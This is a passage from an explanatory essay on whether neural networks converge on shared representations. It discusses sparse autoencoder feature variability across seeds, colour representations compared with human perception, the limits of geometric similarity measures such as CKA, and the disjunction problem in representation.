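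It is also unclear how strongly matching features show that two models represent the world alike. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of one language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them appeared under different seeds. Because the language model was the same, the differences came from the method. If two descriptions of one network can share only 30% of their features while descriptions of two different networks share nearly all, the studies must be using very different standards for a match.

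Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the text. The others matter little individually, but they reflect groups of directions that do recur and that each autoencoder divides differently. Similarly, the two models of a gear store the same information in different combinations. A feature with no counterpart in another network is therefore weak evidence that the networks have different ontologies.

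### Comparisons with people

Colour is a clear example of agreement between models and people. Huh and colleagues compared three arrangements of colours. The first was a standard colour space, in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The second was based on how often colours appeared within four pixels of each other in photographs, and the third on language models' representations of 20 colour words. After rotation and rescaling, the three arrangements were roughly the same.

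Scale seems to have narrowed the gap here. An earlier study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which Huh and colleagues extended, found that larger language models arranged colours in a way closer to how people see them. But people wrote the text these models learned from, so some of the agreement comes from the writers. Even the photographs partly reflect human vision, since cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

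Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that image similarity ratings derived from networks are close to people's, even without training for that task, and that network activity partly matches brain activity. One of the brain studies found that training data had a large effect on the match, so data as well as size could bring models closer to people.

People and standard image networks also seem to differ in how much they rely on shape and texture, though that difference too depends partly on training. Twenty colour words are too few to show that larger models generally come closer to human categories. Showing that would require comparing people's judgements of many kinds of things with those of models of different sizes trained on the same data.

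### What similar geometry leaves undecided

Even models with a perfect similarity score may not share an ontology. In the gear example, one model stores speed and temperature separately, and the other stores their sum and difference. Every distance in the second model is $\sqrt{2}$ times the corresponding distance in the first, so the neighbours are identical and CKA is exactly 1. Models that store the same quantities can also score low, because multiplying one stored number by 10 can change every neighbour, even though dividing by 10 undoes the change.

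Geometry also doesn't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters the same internal state when it sees a dog and when it sees a fox at dusk. The state might represent dogs, so that the network is mistaken about the fox, or it might represent "dogs or foxes at dusk", so that there is no mistake. Finding the same state in the same position in a second network doesn't help to decide between these readings. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which is close to what Vafa and colleagues did with the orbit transformer.

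*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks arrive at similar structures but rejects the inference from this to a single underlying reality. It objects that representations cannot converge to what Huh and colleagues call "reality", because that is a probability distribution over events and not a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on a representation of that distribution, such as the table of similarities in their idealised argument. But that table records only how often events occur together, so it would be the same whichever of two exactly tied hypotheses was true.
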